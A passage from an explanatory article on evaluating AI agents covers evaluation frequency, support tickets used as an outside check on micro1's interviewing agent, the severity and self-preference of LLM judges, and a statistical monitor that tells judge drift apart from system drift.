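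| 8 weeks | $450 | $1,776 | $2,226 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises these costs by only about a quarter, so the company doesn't need to know q precisely. Across the 95% interval for weekly drift, the recommended gap runs from about two to eight weeks, a much narrower range than 1 to 21. The company's estimate of k matters just as much and is probably harder to get. Zhang and Esposito did not know c or k for micro1, so they recommend no interval.

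The rule also assumes that the company can act on what it learns. At micro1, findings arrived every two weeks, but the production system changed only three times in five months. If nobody can fix the agent until the next quarterly release, weekly scores will mostly reflect the same faults.

### Support tickets as an outside check

An improvement in the index is more convincing if candidates also have fewer problems. From 5 May, the company had daily counts of support tickets, which are requests for help from users. Candidates filed about 46 tickets a day about interviews. That number rose by 3.7% a month, but the number of interviews was rising too, so the increase does not necessarily mean that quality declined.

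Zhang and Esposito used technical-issue tickets, which averaged 312 a day, as a control for interview tickets. The same users file both kinds through the same system, so traffic growth or a change in how staff sort tickets should affect both. A better interviewing agent should mainly reduce interview tickets. Technical-issue tickets grew by about 15% a month, so the ratio of interview tickets to technical-issue tickets fell by about 10% a month.

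The control would be misleading if technical problems elsewhere in the product had become more common, because the ratio would then fall even if interviews had not improved. Dividing by the estimated number of interviews avoids this problem, and tickets per interview fell by 7% a month.

Both results cover the period to mid-September, but the last complete batch of evaluations was on 10 August. When the analysis stops at the end of August, the ratio falls by 8% a month and tickets per interview by 4%, and neither decline is statistically significant at the 5% level. Tickets per interview also rose in June and July, just after the index's largest jump. The tickets are therefore weak support for the index and can't confirm when it changed.

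As with other user complaints, only some of the people affected file tickets. A candidate who hopes to be hired may hesitate to criticise the interviewer. If the mix of candidates changes and the new candidates are more or less hesitant, the number of tickets will change even if the failure rate doesn't.

### Whether evaluation caused the improvement

The company evaluated the agent throughout, so there was no unevaluated version to compare it with. In the change log, 63% of entries fell in the week after reviewers signed off a batch, no more than the 67% expected by chance, and none cites an evaluation finding. Engineers may still have used the findings without recording that they did. Zhang and Esposito suggest that companies log which finding prompted each change and vary how intensively they evaluate over time.

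They also ask how much of the drop in interview tickets the programme must have caused to justify its cost. Reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed an estimated 428 fewer interview tickets than they would have if the ratio of interview to technical tickets had stayed at May's level. Assuming each ticket costs the company $100, evaluation pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. This calculation leaves out the time engineers spend on repairs.

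Esposito is Chief Economist at micro1, according to his Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government faculty page, *Professor Mark Esposito*. The working paper has no competing-interests statement. His position matters because the main finding, that the agent improved although its raw scores were flat, favors the company. Reviewer A's unadjusted scores support the finding, and outsiders could check them with simple arithmetic if the company released the data.

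### LLM judges as raters

Zhang and Esposito argue that each version of an LLM judge should count as a separate rater. Judges do differ in severity. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters on ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. All nine were more likely than the median human to mark comments as hateful. But given their overall severity, they were generally less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Like reviewer B's, their severity varied, so no single correction could remove it.

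A rater's severity can also depend on the design of the rating form. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds that the model GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by nearly half. The order had a statistically significant effect on four of the nine models.

Collecting more scores from the same judge doesn't remove its bias, just as a larger A/B test would not have removed the effect of flattery on GPT-4o's ratings. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes including the judge's severity in the scoring model, much as Zhang and Esposito do. In the benchmark that paper analysed, GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider enough that they would win about 60% of otherwise even comparisons, though the paper gives no confidence interval for that figure.

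A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of judgments and found no statistically significant gain from one release to the next. On one set, the latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A team that upgrades its judge can therefore lose the ability to compare new scores with last month's without gaining any accuracy.

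Even changing an AI judge's instructions can in effect create a new rater. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which write notes of medical appointments. In that audit, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues advise teams to lock the judge's whole configuration, including the model version, prompts and rubric, and to treat a supplier's update as a new judge even if the product's name stays the same.

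When a team replaces a judge, it can have the old and new versions score the same outputs for a few weeks. This creates the same kind of overlap that made the adjustment possible at micro1. It works only if the supplier announces the change in advance and still offers the old version during those weeks.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

To detect unannounced changes, a team can re-score old outputs, as the imaginary shop could with last year's transcripts. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic monitor. The current judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated, and the monitor reports whether the system has changed, the judge has changed or neither has.

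| Scores on new outputs | Scores on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | The system or its users changed |
| Fall | Fall | The judge became stricter, and the system may have changed too |
| Steady | Fall | A stricter judge is hiding an improvement |
| Steady | Steady | No detectable change, unless the judge overlooks the fault |

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The monitor re-scored one of 200 fixed outputs for every five new ones. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor identified a changed judge in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 fixed outputs, re-scored a quarter as often, it succeeded in four of 60 runs on each type of output.

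That test couldn't show much about how often the monitor wrongly attributes a change to the system, because Li's alarm for the system responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. Giving the judge a stricter prompt was a harder test because it could lower scores. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies, including runs where the system had also got worse, and in all 120 runs on summaries. In the other ten chatbot runs it attributed the change to the system, an error that could lead a team to withdraw a product that works well.

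Teams also need to avoid alarms when nothing has changed. A common method tests the latest scores for a shift each time a new score arrives, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. The risk accumulates over hundreds of tests, and the method raised false alarms in 75% of Li's unchanged streams of chatbot replies.

Li's monitor works like ten bets that the judge has changed, one for each direction of change on each of five scoring criteria. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which the monitor multiplies after every re-scored output by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is the same. In that case, the chance that a stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however often somebody checks. Across the ten bets, the total chance of a false alarm about the judge is therefore at most 10%. The monitor raised a false alarm in two of 60 unchanged streams.

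If the organisation changes its idea of a good answer, the old human ratings of a fixed set become a poor reference, and people have to rate the set again. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that fixed cases can't show whether a judge is still reliable on the patients a clinic sees now, so clinicians should also review fresh cases. One of the researchers co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI. The team presents its requirements as proposals that still need testing.

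Their example is a scribe that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions, its scores can hold steady while such omissions become more common. Adding the item to the rubric may not be enough, since in a study they cite, eight LLM judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Clinicians can look for omissions by comparing notes with the appointments. If 3% of the notes that a judge passes omit such an instruction, checking 100 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.
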